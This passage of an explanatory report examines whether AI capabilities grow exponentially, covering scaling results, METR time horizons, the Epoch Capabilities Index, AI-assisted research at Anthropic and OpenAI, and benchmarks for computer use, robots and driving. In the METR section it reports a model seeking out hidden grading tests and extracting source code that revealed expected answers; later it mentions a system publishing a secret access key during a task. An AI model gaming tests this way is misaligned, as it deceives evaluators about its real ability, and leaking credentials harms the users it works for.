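| 9 billion | 1.89% | 1.72% |

The smallest model could transcribe the audiobooks, but it often wrote nothing when given the list. A model twice as large could use the list, although its ordinary transcription was only 1.4 percentage points better, so the objection is correct here. But the large gain came once, when the models became able to do the task at all. After that, 18 times as many weights lowered the error rate with the list only from 2.40% to 1.72%.

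Speech translation improved over a wider range of model sizes than speech recognition did. As models grew from 1 billion to 9 billion weights, the error rate on audiobooks fell only from 2.3% to 1.9%, while the BLEU score for translating English into German rose from 16.6 to 28.9. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Enlarging the model hardly improved translation from Japanese into English, because the training data contained only one hour of it.

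These results show that small improvements in loss can be important, but they do not support a general rule that ability grows exponentially. Some abilities appear suddenly and then level off, some improve steadily, and others barely change. Chen and colleagues also point to later research showing that more detailed measures can make apparent jumps predictable. A score that gives credit only for complete success may stay at zero while a model is getting closer to the answer.

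### What happens if computing grows more slowly?

Slower growth in computing would slow progress without stopping it. If performance rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the yearly gain is proportional to the logarithm of compute's yearly growth factor. If loss falls as a power law in compute, the exponential rate of its decline is proportional to the same logarithm.

Growth in training compute for leading language models would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x if developers stopped lengthening their training runs, and to about 1.4x if their budgets also stopped growing. The table uses an exponent of 0.05 and leaves out the floor. The last column adds an illustrative assumption that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold every year.

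| Growth in compute per year | Fall in loss per year | Pace compared with 5x growth | Pace if methods also improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 7.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 3.6x | 6.2% | 80% | 88% |
| 1.4x | 1.7% | 21% | 53% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 41% |

With budgets frozen and methods unchanged, progress would continue at about a fifth of its former pace. Better methods would reduce the slowdown, but the last column is probably too favourable. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, so methods might also improve more slowly if compute stopped growing.

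Douglas and Verstyuk point out that devoting a growing share of computing to AI can't offset slower hardware progress forever, because the share can't exceed 100%. They recommend training more researchers, since in their formula 10% more researchers raise output by about 8%, while 10% more computing raises it by only 2%. They leave open how much AI systems might increase researchers' productivity.

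Thompson and colleagues worry more about cost. They estimate that a chess program needs about 2.6 times as much computing for each additional 100 rating points. If computing stopped getting cheaper, each 100-point gain would multiply the cost by the same factor. The first 100 points might be affordable, but gaining 1,000 would multiply the cost by more than 13,000.

Chess performance also kept improving after spending on hardware fell, because chips got cheaper and programs got better. The cost of the hardware behind the leading programs peaked when Deep Blue played Kasparov in 1996 and 1997. By July 2021, the best program had a rating of 3,547, which was 665 points above the highest rating any person had reached.

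## Is the general ability of AI systems growing exponentially?

The length of the software tasks that the best AI systems can complete has doubled every three to seven months, depending on the years measured. A broader index that combines many benchmarks has risen nearly linearly since late 2024, but a linear rise on that index corresponds to exponential growth in task length. Both measures rely mostly on tasks that a computer can grade. The reliability of AI systems in everyday research work at AI companies has improved much more slowly.

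### Why no single benchmark shows the trend

A common way to model a test is to place each system's ability, a, and each problem's difficulty, d, on the same scale. The system solves the problem with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

where k determines how sharply success depends on the difference. If ability rises by the same amount every year, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), multiply by the same factor every year. The table assumes that the odds triple and that all the problems are equally hard.

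| Year | Odds of success | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:27 | 3.6% | |
| 1 | 1:9 | 10% | 6.4 |
| 2 | 1:3 | 25% | 15 |
| 3 | 1:1 | 50% | 25 |
| 4 | 3:1 | 75% | 25 |
| 5 | 9:1 | 90% | 15 |
| 6 | 27:1 | 96.4% | 6.4 |

Ability improves at a constant pace, but the score follows an S-curve. Progress would seem to be accelerating if we saw only the first three years, and slowing if we saw only the last three. Designers of hard benchmarks also pick problems that current systems fail, so a new benchmark nearly always starts on the flat lower part of the curve. Including problems with a wider range of difficulty stretches the curve, but it still flattens as the score approaches 100%.

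Once a benchmark is saturated, researchers replace it with a harder one, and scores on the two are not comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example of how little progress on one test helps predict progress on the next. In 2013 an observer could have extended the curve for speech recognition by two years, but could not have known that reading comprehension scores would rise sharply after 2016. By 2018 language models beat people on a reading test but were still useless for most tasks.

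### How METR measures a time horizon

METR avoids the ceiling by measuring difficulty in human working time, which has no upper limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how the evaluators apply it.

1. METR assembles tasks of very different lengths. The original 170 include steps of programming work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, longer problems in software and cybersecurity, and research problems that occupy an expert for about eight hours.
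2. People with relevant expertise do the tasks while METR times them.
3. Each AI model attempts every task about eight times.
4. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

If t is the human time and h the horizon, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is the earlier formula with the logarithm of the time a person needs as the difficulty, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula doesn't include the model's own working time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

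In August 2025, the forum user tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that METR had measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. These two points give a β of about 0.8. The resulting curve predicts that GPT-5 completes 89% of ten-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low standard and that the main problem with current AI is reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports horizons for that model that support him. The 95% and 99% rows in the next table extend each model's curve from its two published points. They are rough because a few faulty tasks can change them a lot.

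| Success rate | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 95% | about 4 minutes | about 2 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | about 7 seconds |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in three months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Opus 4.5 had become better at long tasks without becoming more reliable on short ones. The 80% horizon soon rose again, reaching four hours with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, according to the writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

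### From four minutes to sixteen hours

*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's rounded estimates for the models up to Opus 4.6. The last figure comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
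| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The doubling time depends on the starting point. The horizon doubled about every 4.7 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, but about every 3.4 months from o1 to Opus 4.6. METR's 2025 paper found a doubling every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace since 2024. In January, METR (2026) published new estimates for 14 models using a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Most of the new estimates were within the error margins of the old ones, but GPT-5's rose from a little over two hours to about three hours.

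These rates lead to very different forecasts. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every seven months gives about 40 hours, or one working week, by February 2027. Doubling every 89 days gives about 200 hours, or five working weeks, by the same date.

The newest estimates are also the least certain. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. The tasks in the original set took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which left few that could set an upper limit on its time horizon. METR first estimated this horizon at 14 and a half hours and later lowered it to 12. The 95% interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, called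 the measurement "extremely noisy", and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The 2025 paper also found that horizons in other fields can be much shorter or longer than in software.

Marcus points out that the same tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95% success. Using those thresholds would help with the ceiling, but cheating is a problem at every success rate. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it was much shorter if runs with cheating counted as failures than if they counted as successes. Neither choice shows whether the model could have done the tasks without cheating. The model sometimes looked for the hidden tests that graded its work, and in one task it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public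 model it had tested with the same software.

### Has the curve already started to flatten?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They took the horizons of 15 models that had each been among the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted

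horizon = ceiling / (1 + e^(−(a × date + b)))

METR had also considered an S-curve and placed its turning point, after which growth slows, far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed the turning point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint. Their curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If the unit is minutes, the typical error was about 5 minutes for their curve and 18 minutes for METR's.

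This comparison unfairly favors the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so overestimating it by a factor of two counts as much for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so an error of a few seconds on GPT-2 has almost no effect, and the fit depends mainly on the last few models. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two, and nobody tested either curve on data it had not been fitted to.

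New results soon contradicted the S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. On the tasks that Ge and colleagues used, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 110 minutes in July. The curve must therefore pass through roughly 100 minutes at its turning point in early June and level off between three and four hours. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the fit, reached 4 hours 49 minutes on those tasks. That estimate has a wide margin of error, but for Opus 4.6 even the low end of the range, 5 hours, is above the ceiling.

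Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which is harder to dismiss:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability comes from the size of a language model and the text it learns from. Reasoning ability comes from training it to work through a problem in steps before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1. Each follows its own S-curve, and the fit determines the constants γ₁ and γ₂. In the fitted model, base ability reached its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, in November 2024, and reasoning ability was due to reach its own in June 2026. The model's total diverges from METR's exponential around July 2026 and flattens.

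Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points grows quickly until the last one turns, though the growth rate falls as each component levels off. This resembles Kurzweil's account of one computing technology replacing another, but Kurzweil assumed that a successor always arrives. Ge and colleagues' model has only two components, so it must flatten regardless of the data. They acknowledge this and leave it to others to judge whether another advance on the scale of reasoning is likely.

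Results from before July 2026 could not distinguish this model from METR's curve, because the two nearly coincide until then, but they suggest that both were too low. Starting from GPT-5's three hours on the revised tasks, a doubling every seven months gives about 5 hours for February 2026 and 9 hours for July. Opus 4.6 had 12 hours and Mythos Preview at least 16. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks and found some abilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So the plateau had not appeared by then, at least not on tasks with checkable answers, though five months is a short test.

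### What a straight line on the ECI means

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the scores of many models on many benchmarks and doesn't use human timings. Epoch AI applies the formula for a single test to every benchmark, giving each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, then uses a computer to search for the values that best fit all the scores together. Models that have taken both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two, so GPT-4 and a 2026 model can be placed on the same scale even if they share no useful test. Epoch AI can add new benchmarks as old ones saturate.

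Epoch estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on this scale since late 2024. OpenAI keeps its own version of the index for its models and found a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

The size of a point is a convention, because Epoch could double every value and halve every benchmark's steepness without changing any prediction. The straight line shows that the odds of a correct answer on any given benchmark have multiplied by a similar factor each year. The ECI resembles the Elo scale in chess in that respect.

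ECI points are easier to interpret when converted to task length. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points a year, every 3.7 months. These rates match METR's recent ones, but the match is partly circular because forecasters derived the rule from models that METR had tested. Still, the rule explains why the same progress can appear as a straight line in ECI points and an exponential in task length.

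Epoch AI looked at a longer period and compared how well several curves fitted four measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizon. On three of the four, progress since 2023 was faster than a single straight line would allow. Two lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate. The results are consistent with Ge and colleagues' view that reasoning drove the recent gains, but they give no sign that those gains were running out.

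The ECI is also a useful check on single results. When METR published its figure for Mythos Preview, some commentators took it as a break from all earlier progress. Marcus replied that Mythos was not far from the existing trend on the ECI, which covers more kinds of test.

### How long are the tasks that AI completes at work?

METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in ways that probably favour machines. Witkin lists several differences in *Against the METR graph*, drawing largely on METR's own paper: a program grades every task, no other people or AI systems are involved, resources are seldom short, and a mistake rarely spoils the whole attempt. He also argues that the people METR timed were too few and unrepresentative.

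In 2026 AI companies began to publish success rates for work that their own staff give to AI agents. Naam calculates that, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths derived from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR's use of programmers who were new to the code may account for up to a factor of ten in this gap, which still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

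The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) can be used to compare growth as well as level. Between March and October, the agents' unaided success rate roughly doubled on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and rose faster on tasks of four to eight hours. The last two rows of the table apply METR's formula to these rates, using three and six hours as the typical task lengths.

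| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's rates, while the implied 80% horizon would take about a year and a half to double. The calculation is crude because each curve has only two points and the 80% horizon is far below the shortest tasks in the data, but its last figure is close to Naam's 16 minutes. It also fits his finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's chart. Like Opus 4.5 on METR's tests, OpenAI's agents improved mainly on long tasks that they had usually failed, and their dependability improved much less.

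OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The figures understate progress if researchers now delegate harder work of the same length, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid requests that fail. Results also vary with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring the training of a model, but in only 25% when writing code for running models.

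METR's November update found a similar divide. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models on coding and mathematics through large amounts of trial and error because a program can check the answers, but nobody has a similarly easy way to grade the choice of a research direction.

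### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI systems help build their successors, the growth rate could increase. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from inside two companies, and some kinds are much better than others.

Measures of activity show the largest changes. Anthropic rates its research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, on which Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a short request under human supervision. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. At OpenAI, daily agent activity per researcher rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days, and the typical researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October. These figures describe inputs to research. In an earlier post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI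 wrote that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

More code does not mean proportionally more research either. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents at least doubled the typical researcher's output. He assumed the new code was as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

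Researchers' own estimates are still higher. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. There are good reasons to discount this. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to be cautious about any such poll. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

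OpenAI asked less directly, by having 101 research employees say what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answers were 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. In the formula that Douglas and Verstyuk use for research output, losing 40% of the staff reduces output by about a third, which would mean that agents raise output by roughly half. Losing 30% of the computing power reduces output by only 7%. Either the employees value computing power far more highly than that formula implies, or they cannot answer such questions consistently.

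The most detailed outside study is METR's review of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR had access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the review's main findings. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

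Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. If Anthropic is now improving twice as fast as before, then without AI it would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up might help others go faster. METR itself warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

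The public record shows a smaller change. Much of METR's evidence comes from models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three that finished training between July and October. Zvi concedes that, based on released models alone, one can argue that the pace jumped once, at Mythos, and did not otherwise change. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is only 17% above Epoch's 14 for the whole field, and the two figures come from different versions of the index and different periods.

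METR directly compared AI and human researchers on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. So far, 82 successive improvements have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. AI was cheaper than human researchers only for budgets below a threshold, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. The record was already highly optimised, which makes further gains hard for anyone, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. But the result fits METR's finding that at Anthropic, AI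 helps mainly as an assistant to human researchers.

Even a confirmed doubling of the pace would not establish that progress is self-reinforcing. If AI assistance doubles the pace once, the ECI follows a steeper straight line, and the time horizon still grows exponentially, with half the doubling time. The time horizon would grow faster than exponentially only if each gain in ability kept raising the pace further. METR's comparison has a single break, in October 2025, and cannot distinguish the two cases, although METR believes AI's contribution grew during the following year. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the review.

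## Why do some human-like tasks improve more slowly than others?

The time horizons that doubled every few months were measured on software tasks. At other tasks, AI systems have started from a much lower level or improved more slowly. People have attributed this to evolution, scarce data, answers that no program can check, the need for reliability, time pressure and rare events. Each explanation fits some tasks but not others. Speech recognition is a good test of all six because its progress has been slow at some times and fast at others.

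### Do slow tasks start lower or improve more slowly?

In July 2025, METR estimated 50% time horizons, the task lengths at which a model succeeds half the time, for several fields outside its own tests. Compared with programming and mathematics, computer use started with a shorter time horizon, and driving improved more slowly.

| Field | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, contest mathematics, science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
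| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40–100 times shorter | Similar, but about two years behind |
| Driving (Tesla's driver-assistance software) | Based on the time between driver takeovers | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | More than an hour, but length is a poor guide to difficulty | Not meaningful |

METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but exponential rates can differ widely. Horizons in contest mathematics doubled about every three months, which multiplies them by 16 in a year. Doubling every 20 months multiplies them by only about 1.5.

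The driving figures come from Tesla owners who record how far their cars go before the driver takes over. METR converts the distance into time and counts an hour without a takeover as success at an hour-long task. If takeovers happen at a constant average rate, once every k minutes, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is

e^(−t/k)

which falls to 50% when t is about 0.69k. Owners may use the software mainly on roads where they trust it. METR also thinks that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo did not publish the data METR needed. The slow rate may therefore describe one company's product better than it describes driving in general.

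The time horizon does not work as a measure for video tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. This does not mean that the model could do 16 hours of human work, because a question about a long film may depend on only two or three scenes, so the number of steps needed hardly grows with the film's length.

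Even where the measure works, the estimates are rough. Many benchmarks publish only one overall score, so METR had to assume how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For one collection of maths problems, the human times come from one METR researcher who timed himself on 28 of them. But the differences between fields are much larger than these errors, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

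### Operating a computer in 2026

OSWorld tests whether an AI system can use an ordinary desktop computer by looking at the screen and operating the mouse and keyboard. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that people succeeded about 73% of the time on the original version and took a median of 112 seconds. The best AI systems of the time scored a little over 40%. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on a revised version of the test.

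That month, researchers led by XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong published a much harder test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). It has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the system has to claim travel expenses. It must read the company's rules, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and react to a new message that arrives while it is working. Graders, mostly programs, check an average of 27 points per task. The partial score gives credit for each point passed, and full completion requires passing all of them.

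| System | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | 44.3% | 77.7% |

The first two rows are from June. The others come from *OSWorld 2.0*, a ranking by Snorkel AI, a research partner of the benchmark, as of late 2026. Snorkel AI lists both Opus 5 results at maximum effort and does not explain why they differ. Steel.dev, a site that tracks published scores, warns in *OSWorld 2* that testers use different releases of the benchmark, different graders and sometimes only part of the tasks. Full completion had clearly risen since June, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

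The two scores differ so much because one mistake fails the whole task. If each task had 27 independent checks, a system would need to pass 97.5% of checks to complete half the tasks. Real failures tend to cluster in the same tasks, so Opus 5 completes far more tasks than its partial score would suggest if the checks were independent.

A rough calculation with METR's formula suggests that computer use still lags behind programming but is improving about as fast, which is also METR's view. Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of computer-use tasks that take a person about 2 minutes and 20.6% of those that take about 96 minutes. A curve through these two points crosses 50% at about 17 minutes, which is an estimate of the model's time horizon. METR's figures for March 2025 imply a horizon of about 2 minutes, so the horizon doubled roughly every five months. But it was still about one-fortieth of the 12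 hours that METR had estimated for an older model, Opus 4.6, on software tasks. The calculation combines two different tests and treats every task as having the median length.

The systems' mistakes have also changed. In the original OSWorld study, more than 75% of a sample of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks. On the new test, the systems usually operate the programs competently, but they forget instructions, miss messages, guess when they should ask the user, and submit work without checking it. In one task, a chat message changes the rules for approving purchases, but the system keeps applying the old ones. Every model tested spent less than 7% of its effort finding and repairing its own errors.

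*OSWorld 2.0* also reports that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 11% were easy for the average system and 44% were hard. These percentages are consistent with a group of only nine tasks, one easy and four hard, and the average included several weak models. Difficulty for people and machines matched more closely on longer tasks. Of those that take a person more than two hours, 76% were also hard for machines.

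### Conversation, household work and driving

In a spoken conversation, a system has to understand the words, notice when the other person has finished and answer without a long pause. In 2026, live transcription was still less accurate than transcription of recorded files, and every system in the dictation test got more than a third of the words wrong when other people were talking in the background. These results cover only listening, so they are at best an upper limit on how well a machine can hold a conversation under the same conditions.

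Household robots need to move around, handle unfamiliar objects and recognise when they cannot do something. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* describes a control program that learns to operate a new robot from fewer than 200 examples, in a few hours of training. That is the developer's own claim, and only selected testers can use the program. The model card (Google DeepMind, July 2026) states that the company evaluated the on-device model mainly on stationary, two-armed robots, and that the risks of mobile robots and whole-body movement are outside the model's current scope. Housework can also involve walking through a cluttered room to find a shirt, which is a different problem from folding it on a table.

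Google DeepMind's robotics announcement of 30 July 2026 introduced a test of whether the system can predict that a task is impossible and ask a person for help. Desktop systems also fail when they guess instead of asking, but a robot's wrong guess can break something.

METR's 20-month doubling time for Tesla's self-driving is based on data up to 2025. Suppose a car needs help once every 100 miles, and its makers want it to go 100,000 miles without help. That requires about ten doublings, which would take nearly 17 years at Tesla's rate, or a little over three years if doublings came every four months.

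### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares machines with people across a wide range of mental abilities rather than on a single task. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests for people. Each of the ten broad abilities is worth 10 points.

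| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

AI improved greatly at mathematics and reasoning, but its score for retaining new information from one day to the next stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues call this uneven pattern "jagged". They leave out physical skills, such as how well a robot uses its hands or keeps its balance.

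GPT-5's six points for hearing consist of all four for transcribing speech and two of the three for its voice. The voice category covers sounding natural and conversing without long delays. GPT-5 got no points for rhythm, judging music or distinguishing the individual sounds in words, for example to decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. A system can therefore transcribe speech well and still do badly at a basic listening exercise. Lippmann found a similar weakness in the speech recognisers of the 1990s.

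The profile compares two products, and part of the rise from zero to six comes from the newer one accepting more kinds of input. The rise therefore does not measure how fast machine hearing improved. GPT-4 could not take in sound at all, although OpenAI already had a good speech recogniser, Whisper, in 2022.

Critics have mostly objected to the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that gains 9 points for scoring 90% on speed, even though it cannot remember anything new. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, so a severe weakness should pull the whole score down. Multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root, instead of adding them, gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total could mislead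 and recommend publishing the full profile with it.

### Evolution, data and checkable answers

The oldest explanation is Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at board games and intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning was a recent addition. Walking feels easy because people do not notice the enormous amount of processing it requires.

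This fits the contrast between contest mathematics and household robots. It fits computer use much less well, because machines have largely learned to see buttons and click on them but now fail at keeping track of an expense claim, a task humans did not evolve to do. Machines also answer questions about hour-long videos, which requires vision, yet METR found in November 2026 that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At best, the paradox helps explain which tasks started out hard. It does not predict how quickly machines improve at them, and Moravec himself expected faster computers to solve much of the problem.

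A more specific explanation is that training data is scarce for some tasks. Language models can learn from a vast amount of text, but there is no comparable collection of recorded robot movements. Google DeepMind claims that its model can adapt to new robots with fewer than 200 examples, which suggests that earlier training can partly make up for the shortage. But Tesla can gather recordings from its customers' cars, and its driving software still improved slowly. The amount of data matters less if most of it shows ordinary driving on easy roads.

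Another explanation is that models improve fastest where a program can check their answers. This fits both their rapid gains in mathematics and programming and their failure to design useful evaluations for METR. METR also suspects that models improve faster on benchmarks than on real work because benchmark tasks are easy to run and score.

OSWorld 2.0 complicates this explanation, because programs check nearly 90% of the score, yet full completion was only 20.6% in June. But those checks were hard to build. The researchers had to recreate 31 websites, write 27 checks for an average task, and look for ways a system could earn credit without doing the work. Even if a program can check a task in principle, turning it into thousands of training exercises may still take a lot of work.

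### Reliability, reaction time and rare cases

A chatbot that makes a mistake in one conversation out of a hundred may be useful, but a driver with that error rate would be dangerous. If failures occur at a constant rate, as METR assumes for driving, the horizon for 99% success is about 1/69 as long as the horizon for 50%. Desktop work can require just as much reliability. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a system successfully uploaded a project but published a secret access key along with it.

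High standards explain why it takes longer before people can rely on a machine, but not why the machine improves slowly. METR's measure for Tesla is based directly on failures, and it doubled every 20 months, a rate that does not depend on the standard a regulator sets. A programming tool could improve at the same rate as a car and still become useful years earlier, because it has a lower standard to meet.

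Time limits matter most when the situation changes while the model is reasoning. In another OSWorld 2.0 task, an advertisement drifts across a booking page. The system locates the button that closes it and chooses to click, but by then the button has moved. People can close the advertisement easily. Methods that improve answers through longer reasoning help much more in mathematics contests, where a model can work on a problem for as long as its budget allows.

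But only 6 of the 108 tasks involve a screen that keeps changing in this way, so reaction time cannot explain most of the failures. A system that reacts too slowly to catch a moving button can still finish a long task quickly. In simulations reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model took about 40 minutes per task, less than half the median human time, with a partial score of 72.6%.

Rare cases can slow progress even when data are plentiful. Suppose a car cannot yet handle these situations:

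- 10 kinds that each occur once in 10,000 miles
- 100 kinds that each occur once in 100,000 miles
- 1,000 kinds that each occur once in a million miles

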